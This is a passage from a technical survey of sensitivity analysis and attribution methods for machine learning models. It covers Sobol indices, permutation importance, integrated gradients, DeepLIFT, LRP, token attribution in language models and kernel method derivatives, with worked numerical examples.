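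To estimate a total index, the analyst redraws one input and computes half the average squared change in the prediction, divided by the prediction's variance. Doing this for all d inputs at N sample points takes N(d + 1) model calls. Permutation importance uses nearly the same calculation. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proves that for a perfect predictor and independent inputs, permutation importance measured in squared error is exactly twice the total index before division by the variance.

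Derivatives give an upper limit on the total index. For inputs spread uniformly between 0 and 1,

T_j ≤ E[ (∂f/∂x_j)² ] / (π² · Var(f))

This follows from the Poincaré inequality, which makes precise the idea that a function can't differ much from its average without having a slope somewhere. The bound takes little compute because one backward pass gives all the derivatives at a data point. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (2016) recommends it for screening, since an input with a small bound must have a small total index.

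We learn much less from a large bound. Take f = x₁ + 0.01 · sin(200πx₂), with both inputs uniform between 0 and 1. The derivative with respect to x₁ is always 1. The derivative with respect to x₂ is 2π · cos(200πx₂), whose mean square is 2π² ≈ 19.7. But x₁ contributes a variance of 1/12, while x₂ contributes only 0.01²/2 = 0.00005.

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared derivative | 1 | 19.7 |
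| Variance contributed | 0.083 | 0.00005 |
| Total index | 0.9994 | 0.0006 |
| Upper bound from the derivative | 1.2 | 24 |

The input x₂ is about 20 times as important as x₁ by mean squared derivative, but x₁ is about 1,700 times as important as x₂ by variance. The upper bound of 24 on the index is true but useless, because an index can't exceed 1.

Both rankings are correct, but they are useful for different purposes. The derivative is more useful for judging the effect of small errors, since a measurement error of 0.0025 can change the output by 0.01 through x₂ but only by 0.0025 through x₁. To explain why predictions differ from case to case, the variance is more useful. A one-at-a-time shift of 0.25 would show no effect from x₂, because the sine repeats every 0.01.

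The bound also depends on how the inputs are distributed. The lender's customers earn either 2 or 6. If the predicted risk dropped suddenly at an income of 4, the derivative would be zero for every customer even though income mattered a lot. No bound of this kind holds for inputs with such a gap. *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) adds that the usual inequality fails for some distributions with many extreme values.

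| Measure | Model calls | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| One-at-a-time shift | d + 1 per data point | How does this prediction respond to a change of this size? |
| Occlusion | d + 1 per data point | How would this prediction differ if the input had its reference value? |
| Permutation importance | N(d + 1) | How much does the model's accuracy depend on the input? |
| Partial dependence | K · N per input | What is the average prediction if everybody has this value? |
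| Accumulated local effects | 2N per input | How do predictions change for cases already near this value? |
| LIME | As many as the analyst chooses | Which parts matter in a linear approximation near this case? |
| Shapley values | Up to 2^d sets per prediction | How much of this prediction should each input get credit for? |
| Total Sobol index | N(d + 1) | How much of the variation in predictions involves the input? |
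| Mean squared derivative | N, each with a backward pass | How strongly do small errors in the input affect the output? |

### Sobol indices for a diabetes network

In *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, Miao and Matveev (2025) computed Sobol indices for a network with eight inputs and ten hidden neurons that predicts whether a patient has diabetes. They trained it on 500 patients, and it correctly classified 82.5 per cent of another 200. Glucose, body mass index and age had the highest first-order indices. The estimates settled only gradually as the number of sample points rose from 128 to 65,536.

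They then retrained the network on those three inputs plus insulin, and accuracy was about 80 per cent. With the other four inputs (pregnancies, blood pressure, skin thickness and family history), it was about 69 per cent. This supports the ranking, though the loss from dropping four inputs is only about five test patients. They don't report how many test patients had diabetes, so it's unclear how much better 69 per cent is than always giving the more common answer. The Sobol method varies inputs independently, which would produce combinations such as a 21-year-old with eight pregnancies.

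Miao and Matveev consider Sobol indices impractical for large image networks. VGG-16, an image classifier, takes 3,072 input values for a small colour picture, so computing the total indices with 65,536 sample points would require about 200 million runs of the network, compared with 590,000 for the diabetes network. Miao and Matveev instead shifted single pixels in pictures of airplanes and measured how much the size of the output changed for each block (a group of layers). In VGG-16, the changes shrank from around 1 in the first block to around 0.01 in the fifth. In ResNet-18, whose blocks add their input to their output, the changes were still around 1 in the last stage.

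They conclude that these added connections preserve sensitivity in deep layers. That may be right, but different blocks can produce outputs on very different scales, and the comparison doesn't adjust for this. *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks* (2025) makes Sobol indices practical for larger networks by varying whole-image edits, such as erasing a region, instead of individual pixels. It finds that even the deepest layers respond to simple edits.

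### Cases the network never saw

The main objection to these methods is that changing one input while holding correlated inputs fixed creates cases unlike anything in the training data. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men, and the importance score then depends partly on what the model predicts for them.

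For the lender, the score for spending depends entirely on such cases. Shuffling spending raises the network's average error but doesn't change the error of the formula 26.5 − 2.75x₁. The formula and the network give different outputs only for people who earn 2 and spend 4, or earn 6 and spend 2.

Hooker and Mentch tested the problem on simulated data with ten inputs and a linear outcome. The first five inputs all had a coefficient of 1, and the ninth had 1.2. When the inputs were independent, random forests and neural networks ranked them correctly. When the first two had a correlation of 0.9, both ranked that pair above the other three inputs with a coefficient of 1, and often above the ninth. Linear regression still gave the right order. In a simpler simulation, the predictions of 100 networks differed most at points far from the training data, the kind that shuffling produces.

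The evidence that shuffling exaggerates the importance of correlated inputs is stronger for random forests than for neural networks. When Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-input experiment, shuffling had this effect on the two correlated inputs only in the random forest. The neural network's scores stayed close to those for independent inputs, perhaps because it had learned the linear rule well enough to extrapolate.

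Partial dependence can also fail for an accurate network. Apley simulated two nearly equal inputs, with the outcome x₁ + x₂² plus noise, and trained a network on each of 50 datasets. The networks predicted about as well as the noise allowed. The accumulated local effects were close to the true curves every time, but many partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

The most extreme results come from a linear regression that Borgonovo and colleagues fitted to Boston house prices, with interactions between pairs of inputs. The model predicted well on test data. For one house, it predicted a price of 6.0 (in thousands of dollars) against a true value of 8.8, yet SHAP gave the property-tax rate an attribution of +448. The calculation had included combinations of inputs for which the model predicted a price of −1,000. In a neural network trained on the same data, shuffling made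 access to highways look about four times as important as a restricted version of shuffling did, but the order of the leading inputs was much the same. The size of the distortion therefore depends heavily on how a model extrapolates.

### Keeping perturbations realistic

*Conditional sampling* replaces an input only with values that are plausible given the others. Borgonovo and colleagues transform each input to a normal distribution, predict it from the other inputs, shuffle only the prediction errors, and transform back. The new cases have the same distribution as the real ones if the data fit a Gaussian copula, a model that describes all dependence through correlations between normal variables. For the Boston regression, this method reduced the importance of land zoned for large lots from about 220 to 0.7. The package *shapr* (2025) computes conditional Shapley values in R and Python.

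However, a conditional score measures only the information that an input adds to the others. In the ten-input simulation, the first input's true conditional importance falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when its correlation with the second rises to 0.9, even though its coefficient is still 1. In the lender example, income and spending both score zero because each reveals the other. A low conditional score can therefore be as misleading about what the network computes as a high score from shuffling.

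Accumulated local effects use small perturbations instead, which works well for plotting an input's effect, but turning the plots into importance scores is harder. Borgonovo and colleagues tried two such scores on the ten-input simulation. One gave a ranking far from the true conditional ranking, and the other treated the correlated inputs as if they were independent.

Retraining the model without an input, or with its column shuffled, also avoids unrealistic test cases. Hooker and Mentch found that scoring inputs this way ranked them nearly the same as conditional sampling did. When they predicted hourly bicycle rentals with a random forest, temperature looked important when it was shuffled without retraining, but quite unimportant with retraining. However, retraining requires a new model for each input, and these models may use the remaining inputs differently from the original.

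*Training with masks* needs only one new model. The analyst hides random inputs during training and marks them as missing, so the network learns to make predictions for masked cases. If training minimises squared error, the best prediction for a masked case is the average outcome given the visible inputs. The network therefore approximates the conditional version of an absent input without a separate model of how the inputs are related. The method still credits an input for information it carries about other inputs, and it can't explain a network already trained without masks.

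## How is a single prediction divided among its inputs?

Shapley values divide a prediction among its inputs exactly, but they are slow to compute. Gradients are much faster to compute, but they measure sensitivity, so an attribution method has to turn them into shares of the prediction.

### Saturation

A saliency map colours each pixel by the absolute value of its derivative, so it can't distinguish pixels that support the predicted class from pixels that count against it. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) left it out of their comparison for this reason in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*.

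Saturation is a more serious problem. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a network that has one input:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

As x rises from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, and it stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the derivative is 0, so a saliency map assigns x zero attribution, even though x is the only input and the output would be 0 if x were 0. The same happens with income for the lender's applicant.

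*Gradient times input* multiplies each derivative by the input's value. In a linear model, this gives each input's exact contribution. Ancona and colleagues use the example of two investments, x₁ and x₂, that grow to a total of 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The second returns far more per dollar, but if somebody puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributes 105,000 of the final 115,000.

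Multiplying the gradient by the input is unreliable for nonlinear functions. Where the function saturates, the gradient is zero, so the attribution is zero even if the input contributed to the output. The method can also count the same effect twice. For f = x₁ · x₂ at (2, 3), the derivatives are 3 and 2, so each input gets an attribution of 6. The attributions add up to 12, but the output is 6.

### Integrated gradients

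*Integrated gradients*, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

For the saturated function with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1. For x₁ · x₂ with a baseline of (0, 0), the line passes through the points (2α, 3α). The derivative with respect to x₁ is 3α, which averages 1.5, so x₁ gets 2 · 1.5 = 3. The derivative with respect to x₂ is 2α, which averages 1, so x₂ gets 3 · 1 = 3. The two attributions add up to the output of 6.

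This property is called *completeness*, and it holds for any baseline. To prove it, write g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) for the output along the line. By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σ (x_i − x′_i) · ∂f/∂x_i

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0) = f(x) − f(x′) on the left and the sum of the attributions on the right. The kinks in a ReLU network don't affect this result as long as the line crosses them only at isolated points.

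Software approximates the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points. With 20 points, the attributions for x₁ · x₂ are 3.15 each, which is 5 per cent too high. With 300 points, they are 3.01. By completeness, the attributions should add up to the change in the prediction, so if they don't, the analyst needs more points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to get within 5 per cent, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network.

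They also used the method to find a fault in a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given protein. Several atoms in the same molecule had identical attributions even though they were bonded to different atoms. The network's design did not fully combine information about atoms with information about their bonds, so it could not distinguish those atoms.

### Two complete answers that disagree

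Sundararajan and colleagues justify their method by axioms, because they could not find an experiment that separates a network's errors from an attribution method's errors. Besides completeness, they want an attribution method to satisfy:

- *sensitivity*: if the input and the baseline differ in one variable and give different predictions, that variable gets a nonzero score
- *dummy*: a variable that the function doesn't depend on gets zero
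- *implementation invariance*: two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions
- *linearity*: the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their attributions
- *symmetry*: two variables that are interchangeable in the function, and have equal values in both the input and the baseline, get equal scores

Economists had already studied the same problem when working out how to share the cost of a joint project. Their results imply that integrating the gradient along any path from baseline to input satisfies every axiom here except possibly symmetry. The straight line is the only single path that always satisfies symmetry too.

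Averaging over several paths can also satisfy all the axioms. Shapley values with a fixed baseline do this, using one path for each ordering of the inputs, but their attributions can differ from those of integrated gradients. Take f = x₁² · x₂ at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients averages the derivatives 2α² and α² along the straight line, giving 2/3 to x₁ and 1/3 to x₂. Shapley values change one input at a time, and the output rises from 0 to 1 only when the second input changes. Each input comes second in one of the two orderings, so each gets 1/2.

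Shapley values depend only on predictions in which each input is either fully present or fully absent. For those cases, x₁² · x₂ equals x₁ · x₂, so the exponent has no effect on the scores. Integrated gradients also depends on the values in between, where x₁ has the steeper slope. Lundberg and Lee's proof that Shapley values are the only suitable attributions doesn't settle the disagreement, because one of their conditions rules out any influence from the values in between.

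The difference is larger for min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit, because x₁ is the smaller input everywhere on the line, while the Shapley values are 1/2 each. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one of these answers is somewhat subjective. Integrated gradients is better for identifying which input limits the output, while Shapley values are better for identifying which inputs the output needs, since setting either to zero would reduce the output to zero.

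### Choosing a baseline

Completeness guarantees that the attributions add up to the difference from the baseline, so a different baseline changes what they add up to. These are the integrated gradients for the lender's applicant, who earns 6, spends 4 and has a predicted risk of 10 per cent:

| Baseline customer | Predicted risk at baseline | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average: earns 4, spends 3 | 13 | −5 | +2 |
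| Poorer group: earns 2, spends 2 | 21 | −15 | +4 |
| All zeros: earns 0, spends 0 | 27 | −25 | +8 |
| Earns 5, spends 3 | 8 | 0 | +2 |

Each row is correct for a different comparison. An applicant who was refused a loan would probably find a comparison with an approved customer most useful. Software often uses an all-zeros baseline by default, but this lender has no customers whose inputs are all zero.

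For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a prediction near zero and no signal of its own, such as a black image. A near-zero prediction isn't enough, because someone could alter a photograph of a microscope very slightly so that the network's score for "elephant" drops to zero, and the attributions would then partly describe the altered photograph. They note that random noise also has no signal, but prefer black because it can give cleaner pictures, a reason based on appearance rather than faithfulness. The formula multiplies by x_i − x′_i, so with a black baseline, a black pixel always gets an attribution of zero, even if the network recognises an object by its black parts.

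Sarpong and Commey list other options, including a blurred copy of the image, a paraphrase of a sentence, and an average over baselines drawn from the training data. For the lender's applicant, averaging over the two groups of customers gives −7.5 for income and +2 for spending, the same as the interventional Shapley values. The two methods agree here because the lender's network adds separate effects of income and spending. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution depends on such assumptions and that researchers should report the baseline with the result.

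### Relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts with the output and passes it backwards, layer by layer, as "relevance". Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed to its total input. If neuron i sends the value z_ji to neuron j, which also adds a constant b_j, then i receives

r_i = Σ_j r_j · z_ji / (Σ_k z_jk + b_j)

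This version is called the ε rule, after a very small number it adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. *DeepLIFT* works the same way but divides up changes from a baseline. It first runs the network on the baseline and records what every neuron received, then divides up the difference between the baseline output and the output for the actual input.

Ancona and colleagues prove that both methods amount to an ordinary backward pass with a different number in place of each activation's slope. If σ is the activation, z is what the neuron receives and z̄ is what it receives at the baseline, then:

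| Method | What replaces the slope σ′(z) | The result is multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | nothing | x |
| LRP (ε rule) | σ(z) / z | x |
| DeepLIFT (original rule) | (σ(z) − σ(z̄)) / (z − z̄) | x − x′ |

The earlier network 2 · tanh(x₁ + 0.5x₂) + tanh(x₁ − x₂) outputs 1.06 at (0.5, 1). Gradient times input gives attributions of 0.81 and −0.37, whose sum before rounding is only 0.45. LRP replaces the two neurons' slopes of 0.42 and 0.79 with 0.76 and 0.92, which gives attributions of 1.22 and −0.16. These add up to the output of 1.06.

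With a baseline of zero, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients also give 1.22 and −0.16. The two methods always agree when a network has one hidden layer and a linear output, because each neuron's total input then changes at a constant rate along the line from the baseline to the input, which makes its average slope equal to the ratio that DeepLIFT uses. In deeper networks, DeepLIFT multiplies the layers' average slopes together, while integrated gradients averages the product of the slopes, so their results can differ. Ancona and colleagues found that the two methods usually gave very similar results, especially for simple networks.

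Because DeepLIFT works layer by layer, its results can depend on how a network is built. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with two networks:

f = max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))

g = max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

The networks f and g give the same output for every input, including an output of 1 at (3, 1). With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients attributes 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in both networks. DeepLIFT gives the same attributions for f, but 2 and −1 for g. In f, the outer neuron's input rises from −1 at the baseline to 1 at (3, 1), while its output rises from 0 to 1, so the ratio of output change to input change is 1/2. In g, this ratio is 1 for the outer neuron and 2/3 for the neuron that subtracts 1 from x₁.

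Sundararajan and colleagues report that LRP fails this test too, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats this. However, it depends on which LRP rule the analyst uses. For ReLU, σ(z)/z is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it isn't, which is also the slope. The ε rule is therefore the same as gradient times input in any ReLU network, and it gives 3 and −1 for both f and g. (The remaining −1 goes to the constants.)

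The methods coincide in some other cases:

- In a linear model without a constant, all four methods agree if the baseline is zero.
- LRP and DeepLIFT agree if the baseline is zero, the neurons add no constants, and σ(0) = 0, as it does for tanh and ReLU.
- In a ReLU network without constants, all four agree if the baseline is zero. Shrinking the input towards zero then shrinks what every neuron receives by the same factor, which switches no neuron on or off, so the gradient is the same along the whole line.

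*Robust Explainability* (2021) states that DeepLIFT is equivalent to gradient times input, but this needs conditions like those in the last case.

LRP's ε rule breaks down when the activation function σ isn't zero at zero. The sigmoid is about 0.5 near zero, so a neuron with an input of 0.01 has an output-to-input ratio of about 50, although the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25. A few inputs then get nearly all the relevance. DeepLIFT's attributions can fail to add up to the output when a network multiplies activations together. For max(0, x₁ − 1) · max(0, x₂) at (3, 1), the output is 2, but each input gets an attribution of 2, for a total of 4. Language models multiply activations in every attention layer, so neither method works on them without special rules.

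### Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad

*Grad-CAM* stops the backward pass at a late convolutional layer, before it reaches the pixels. In an image network, this layer produces a set of small maps, each showing where in the picture some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the output's gradient over each map to get one weight per map, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. The result is often 7 or 14 cells wide, and software enlarges it to the size of the picture. For a photo of a dog on a sofa, it can show that the network responded to the dog and not the sofa, but it is too coarse to show which of the dog's pixels mattered.

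*SmoothGrad* adds random noise to the input many times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy and averages the results. In the lender's network, the sensitivity to income jumps from −5 to 0 between the customers who earn 4,990 and 5,010 dollars. If we add noise to income with a standard deviation of 100 dollars, their average sensitivities become about −2.7 and −2.3. Two nearly identical customers now get nearly identical explanations, which seems more reasonable. But these are the slopes of a smoothed version of the network, and the network the lender uses doesn't have either slope anywhere.

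### Why image gradients look noisy

A saliency map of an image network usually looks grainy. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025), Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues argue that the grain reflects a real property of the network. They trace it to the abrupt changes of slope in ReLU networks, which can depend on very fine detail, sometimes on single pixels.

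To measure graininess, they treat the map as a sum of waves, from broad ones that change slowly across the picture to fine ones that change from one pixel to the next. If S(ω) is the share of the map's power at frequency ω, the *expected frequency* is

EF = ∫ ω · S(ω) dω

A higher value means a grainier map. There is a mathematical argument that, for data such as images, in which neighbouring inputs are strongly correlated, sharper changes in the network's function produce more fine-scale variation in its gradient.

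One experiment tested whether ReLU causes the grain by replacing it with a smooth version, (1/β) · ln(1 + e^(βz)), which approaches ReLU as β grows. Networks were trained on four image datasets, with ten random starts for each. On average, the expected frequency rose with β on all four datasets. Since the networks differed only in their activation, this is good evidence that ReLU causes much of the grain. It probably isn't the only cause, because the results still varied between random starts at the same β.

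The *explanation gap* measures what smoothing costs. If a method in effect explains a smoothed function f̃ instead of f, the gap is the squared difference between their gradients, added up over the data:

G = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx

For most methods nobody can write down f̃, so Mehrpanah and colleagues use the change in expected frequency as a substitute. They averaged it over 1,000 images for two networks trained on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. (The values are multiplied by 10,000.)

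| Method | ReLU network: frequency | ReLU network: gap | Smooth network (β = 0.9): frequency | Smooth network: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.394 | 0.005 | 0.204 | 0.002 |

SmoothGrad makes the ReLU network's maps about a quarter less grainy but introduces a large gap. Training the network with a smooth activation reduces the grain by almost half with no gap, because the plain gradient is then already smooth. This only helps people who can choose the activation before training, and the smooth networks usually took longer to train. Grad-CAM also had the largest gap for two networks trained on the much larger ImageNet collection. SmoothGrad changed almost nothing for one of these, a vision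 transformer.

The substitute for the gap is a weak measure of faithfulness. Shifting or rotating a map doesn't change its expected frequency, so a completely wrong map could have a gap of zero. The measure also uses the plain gradient as the ground truth. That is reasonable for SmoothGrad, which estimates a sensitivity, but less so for integrated gradients, which estimates a contribution and should differ from the gradient whenever the network saturates. The table does show that integrated gradients leaves the grain in place, so averaging along a line to a black image does not replace smoothing.

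### From pixels to words

A language model divides text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers called an *embedding* for each. We take a derivative with respect to each number in the embedding, because we can't take one with respect to a word. This gives hundreds or thousands of derivatives per token, which the analyst has to combine into one score. Adding up the attributions within each token gives a score that can be positive or negative, and preserves completeness. Treating the list as a vector and taking its length gives a score that is never negative.

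For the baseline, Sundararajan and colleagues set every embedding to zero. No real sentence looks like this, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so zero is the natural limit as a word becomes less important. They tried this baseline on a network that predicts what kind of answer a question needs. Attributions were high for sensible phrases such as "how many" when the network predicted a number, but also for the name "charles" when it predicted a yes-or-no answer.

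Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, found that a zero baseline can work badly for modern language models. In one example, LLaMA-3.2, a small model from Meta, continues a sentence with the word "liberal". The plain gradient highlighted "Columbia", the word responsible for that prediction, but integrated gradients assigned most of the influence to the first few tokens.

To find out why, they looked at the gradient at each point along the line. When the embeddings are almost zero, the input is unlike anything in the training data. The model then directs much of its attention to the first tokens, whatever they are, a behavior called an *attention sink*. The gradients are also very large there, so this part of the line dominates the average. One likely reason for the large gradients is that these models rescale each embedding to a standard size before using it, which magnifies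 any small change to a tiny embedding. Further along the line, words such as "and" often got the highest scores. The calculation took about 20 times as long as computing a single gradient.

### Jacobian Scopes

Liu and colleagues propose going back to the gradient at the actual input. Write y for the model's final hidden state, the list of numbers from which it computes the probability of every possible next token. If J_t is the matrix of derivatives of y with respect to the embedding of token t, and v is a direction chosen by the analyst, the token's influence is

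‖vᵀ J_t‖

This is the furthest that a very small change to the embedding can move y in the direction v, per unit of change. One backward pass gives it for all tokens. They suggest three directions:

- *Semantic Scope* uses the direction that raises the score of one chosen next token.
- *Fisher Scope* uses the direction in which a small change to y alters the whole set of probabilities most.
- *Temperature Scope* uses the direction of y itself, because a longer y makes the model more confident.

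Fisher Scope is useful when there are many good continuations. When LLaMA-3.2 translated Dante's *Inferno*, "world" depended mainly on "mondo", its direct counterpart, while a phrase with no literal equivalent depended on several Italian words. All three scores are sensitivities, so they have no sign, their sum has no particular meaning, and a token whose effect has saturated can still score zero.

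Liu and colleagues compared methods by removing the tokens that each method ranked highest and measuring how much the log-probability of the correct next token fell. A larger fall means that the method found tokens the model needed. They tested six open models with one to four billion parameters on predicting the last word of a story passage and on translating from German to English. Fisher or Temperature Scope did significantly better than the best older method in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task.

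The results for integrated gradients were more mixed than their conclusion that it "performs poorly for LLMs". They also depend on whether a removed token becomes a list of zeros or a padding token, which is a filler with its own embedding:

| Model and task | Zeros: integrated gradients | Zeros: gradient times input | Padding: integrated gradients | Padding: gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
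| LLaMA-3.2 3B, stories | 0.69 | 1.12 | 0.77 | 1.32 |
| Gemma-3 1B, stories | 0.69 | 1.56 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, stories | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.80 | 1.81 |
| Gemma-3 4B, translation | 1.34 | 1.17 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

Integrated gradients was clearly worse for the larger LLaMA model regardless of how tokens were removed. For Qwen, it performed as well as gradient times input. For the smaller Gemma model, its large disadvantage disappeared when padding replaced the removed tokens. For the larger Gemma model, it was the best method on translation when zeros replaced the removed tokens.

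Two choices by Liu and colleagues may also have hurt its performance. They used only 20 points on the line, although Sundararajan and colleagues had needed at least 100 for translation. They also scored each token by the length of its attribution vector, so a token that counted against the correct word could rank as highly as one that supported it. Removing a token that counted against the correct word makes that word more likely.

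### A baseline the model has learned

Models that train with a mask token have a more natural baseline. Training a *masked diffusion* language model involves replacing a random share of the tokens, from almost none to almost all, with a special mask token and having the model predict the originals. The mask's embedding therefore comes to represent a token that is there but unknown.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explain the outputs of Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs, by computing integrated gradients from the mask's embedding to each token's real embedding. They argue that zeros and padding tokens cannot serve as the starting point in ordinary language models, because those models never learned to treat them as missing information. The evidence from Liu and colleagues supports this for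 some models.

Madsen and colleagues also say the model was trained on every state along the line. But training only uses complete masks and complete words, not embeddings halfway between the two. Using the mask fixes the problem at the end of the line, where it was worst for LLaMA, but we don't know how the model behaves in the middle. Replacing one token at a time with the mask and running the model again would avoid the middle, but it would take one run per token. With either method, as with occlusion, a word may get little credit if its neighbours make it easy to predict, like "York" in "New York City".

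*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2026) applies the idea inside the network. A diffusion language model fills in its answer over many steps. At a given layer and step, Aswal and Hudelot record the model's internal activations twice, once with the real prompt and once with every prompt token masked, and integrate the gradient along the line between the two. The resulting scores add up to how much the prompt changes the model's confidence in its answer.

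Aswal and Hudelot tested the method on a small model that predicted whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. In one example with "channel", the two occurrences of the word had the largest scores. The word "France" counted slightly against the answer in the first layers and in favour of it later. The model predicted yes too often, and they wondered whether its yes and no answers drew on the prompt at different depths. The attributions did not support this, since those for both answers were centred just above layer 7 of 24.

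Scores for deeper layers need more careful interpretation than scores for the input. By layer 7, attention has mixed information from the whole text into every position, so a high score at the position of "France" may partly reflect other words.

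## How are kernel methods explained?

Unlike a trained neural network, a *kernel method* keeps the examples it learned from and predicts by measuring how similar a new case is to each of them. Analysts can therefore explain its predictions by pointing to those examples as well as by taking derivatives.

### A weighted sum of similarities

A *kernel* is a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two cases are. The most common one is the Gaussian kernel:

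k(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²)

It equals 1 when the cases are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, faster for a larger γ.

Training looks for a function f that fits the data but isn't too complicated. It minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on the size of f, which for the Gaussian kernel is larger for wigglier functions. There are infinitely many candidates, but the *representer theorem* states that the best one always has the form

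f(x) = Σ α_i k(x, x_i)

where x_i is the i-th training case and α_i its weight. The proof splits any candidate into a sum of this form and a remainder. The remainder is zero at every training case, so it can't improve the fit, but it does increase the penalty.

The main kernel methods differ in how they choose the weights:

- *Kernel ridge regression* minimises squared errors, which gives α = (K + λI)⁻¹y. Here K holds the similarities between all pairs of training cases, y holds their outcomes, and λ is the strength of the penalty.
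- A *Gaussian process* treats f as random, with k as the covariance between its values at two points. Its average prediction follows the same formula, with λ as the variance of the noise, and it also gives a variance for each prediction.
- A *support vector machine* (SVM) classifies a case by the sign of f plus a constant. Training cases well on the correct side of the boundary get zero weight, and the rest are called support vectors.

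### Which past cases led to the prediction?

For example, a model might have one input, γ = 1, and two training cases at 0 and 1 with weights −1 and 2. At x = 0.5, both similarities are e^(−0.25) ≈ 0.78, so the case at 0 contributes −0.78 and the case at 1 contributes 1.56, giving a prediction of 0.78.

These contributions are exact but easy to misread, because a weight is not an outcome. In kernel ridge regression, rearranging the formula for the weights gives

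α_i = (y_i − f(x_i)) / λ

so each weight is the error that the model still makes on that case, divided by λ. If λ = 0.5, the two training outcomes are −0.76 and 2.63, and the model predicts −0.26 and 1.63 for them. A case with a high outcome gets a negative weight if the model overshoots it, and a case that the model fits exactly drops out of the sum.

An analyst could instead multiply each outcome by its *leverage*, the change in the prediction per unit change in that outcome (0.42 for both cases here), or retrain the model without the case.

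| Influence on the prediction at 0.5 | Case at 0 | Case at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight times similarity | −0.78 | +1.56 |
| Outcome times leverage | −0.32 | +1.10 |
| Change from including the case in training | −0.59 | +1.18 |

Only the first two rows add up to the prediction. Someone who asks which past cases led to a decision probably wants the third, because it's the only row that compares the prediction with what it would have been without a given case.

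### The slope as a sum over training cases

The weights don't depend on x, so the derivative of the prediction is the same weighted sum with kernel derivatives in place of similarities:

∂f/∂x_j = Σ α_i · ∂k(x, x_i)/∂x_j

A network's derivative is a product over layers, whereas this is a sum over training cases. For the Gaussian kernel, the chain rule gives

∂k(x, x_i)/∂x_j = −2γ(x_j − x_ij) · k(x, x_i)

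In the example, the kernel derivatives at 0.5 are −0.78 for the case at 0 and +0.78 for the case at 1. Multiplying them by the weights gives 0.78 and 1.56, which add up to a slope of about 2.34. The case at 0 lowers the prediction but makes the slope steeper, because its effect weakens as x increases.

Many models use a version of the Gaussian kernel with a separate *length scale* ℓ_j for each input, known as the ARD kernel (for "automatic relevance determination"):

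k(x, x′) = σ_f² · exp(−½ Σ (x_j − x′_j)² / ℓ_j²)

Differentiating once and then again gives

∂k/∂x_j = −[(x_j − x′_j) / ℓ_j²] · k

∂²k/∂x_j² = [(x_j − x′_j)² / ℓ_j⁴ − 1/ℓ_j²] · k

*Kernel Methods and Their Derivatives* (Johnson, Laparra and colleagues, 2020) lists derivatives for the common kernels, but its ARD entries appear to contain sign errors. The first derivative lacks its minus sign, which would turn the slope of 2.34 into −2.34. The second derivative has +1/ℓ_j², which would make the kernel curve upwards at its peak. The entries for the ordinary Gaussian kernel are correct.

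An SVM outputs only a class, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the boundary between classes, where it is undefined. Johnson and colleagues replace the sign function with tanh, which multiplies the slope of the decision function f by 1 − tanh²(f). The result is large only near the boundary.

### Sensitivity maps of Europe

A *sensitivity map* is the squared derivative of the prediction with respect to each input, averaged over the data points. It is the square of the root mean square sensitivity used for networks. Averaging over the inputs instead gives a score for each data point, which shows where small changes affect the prediction most.

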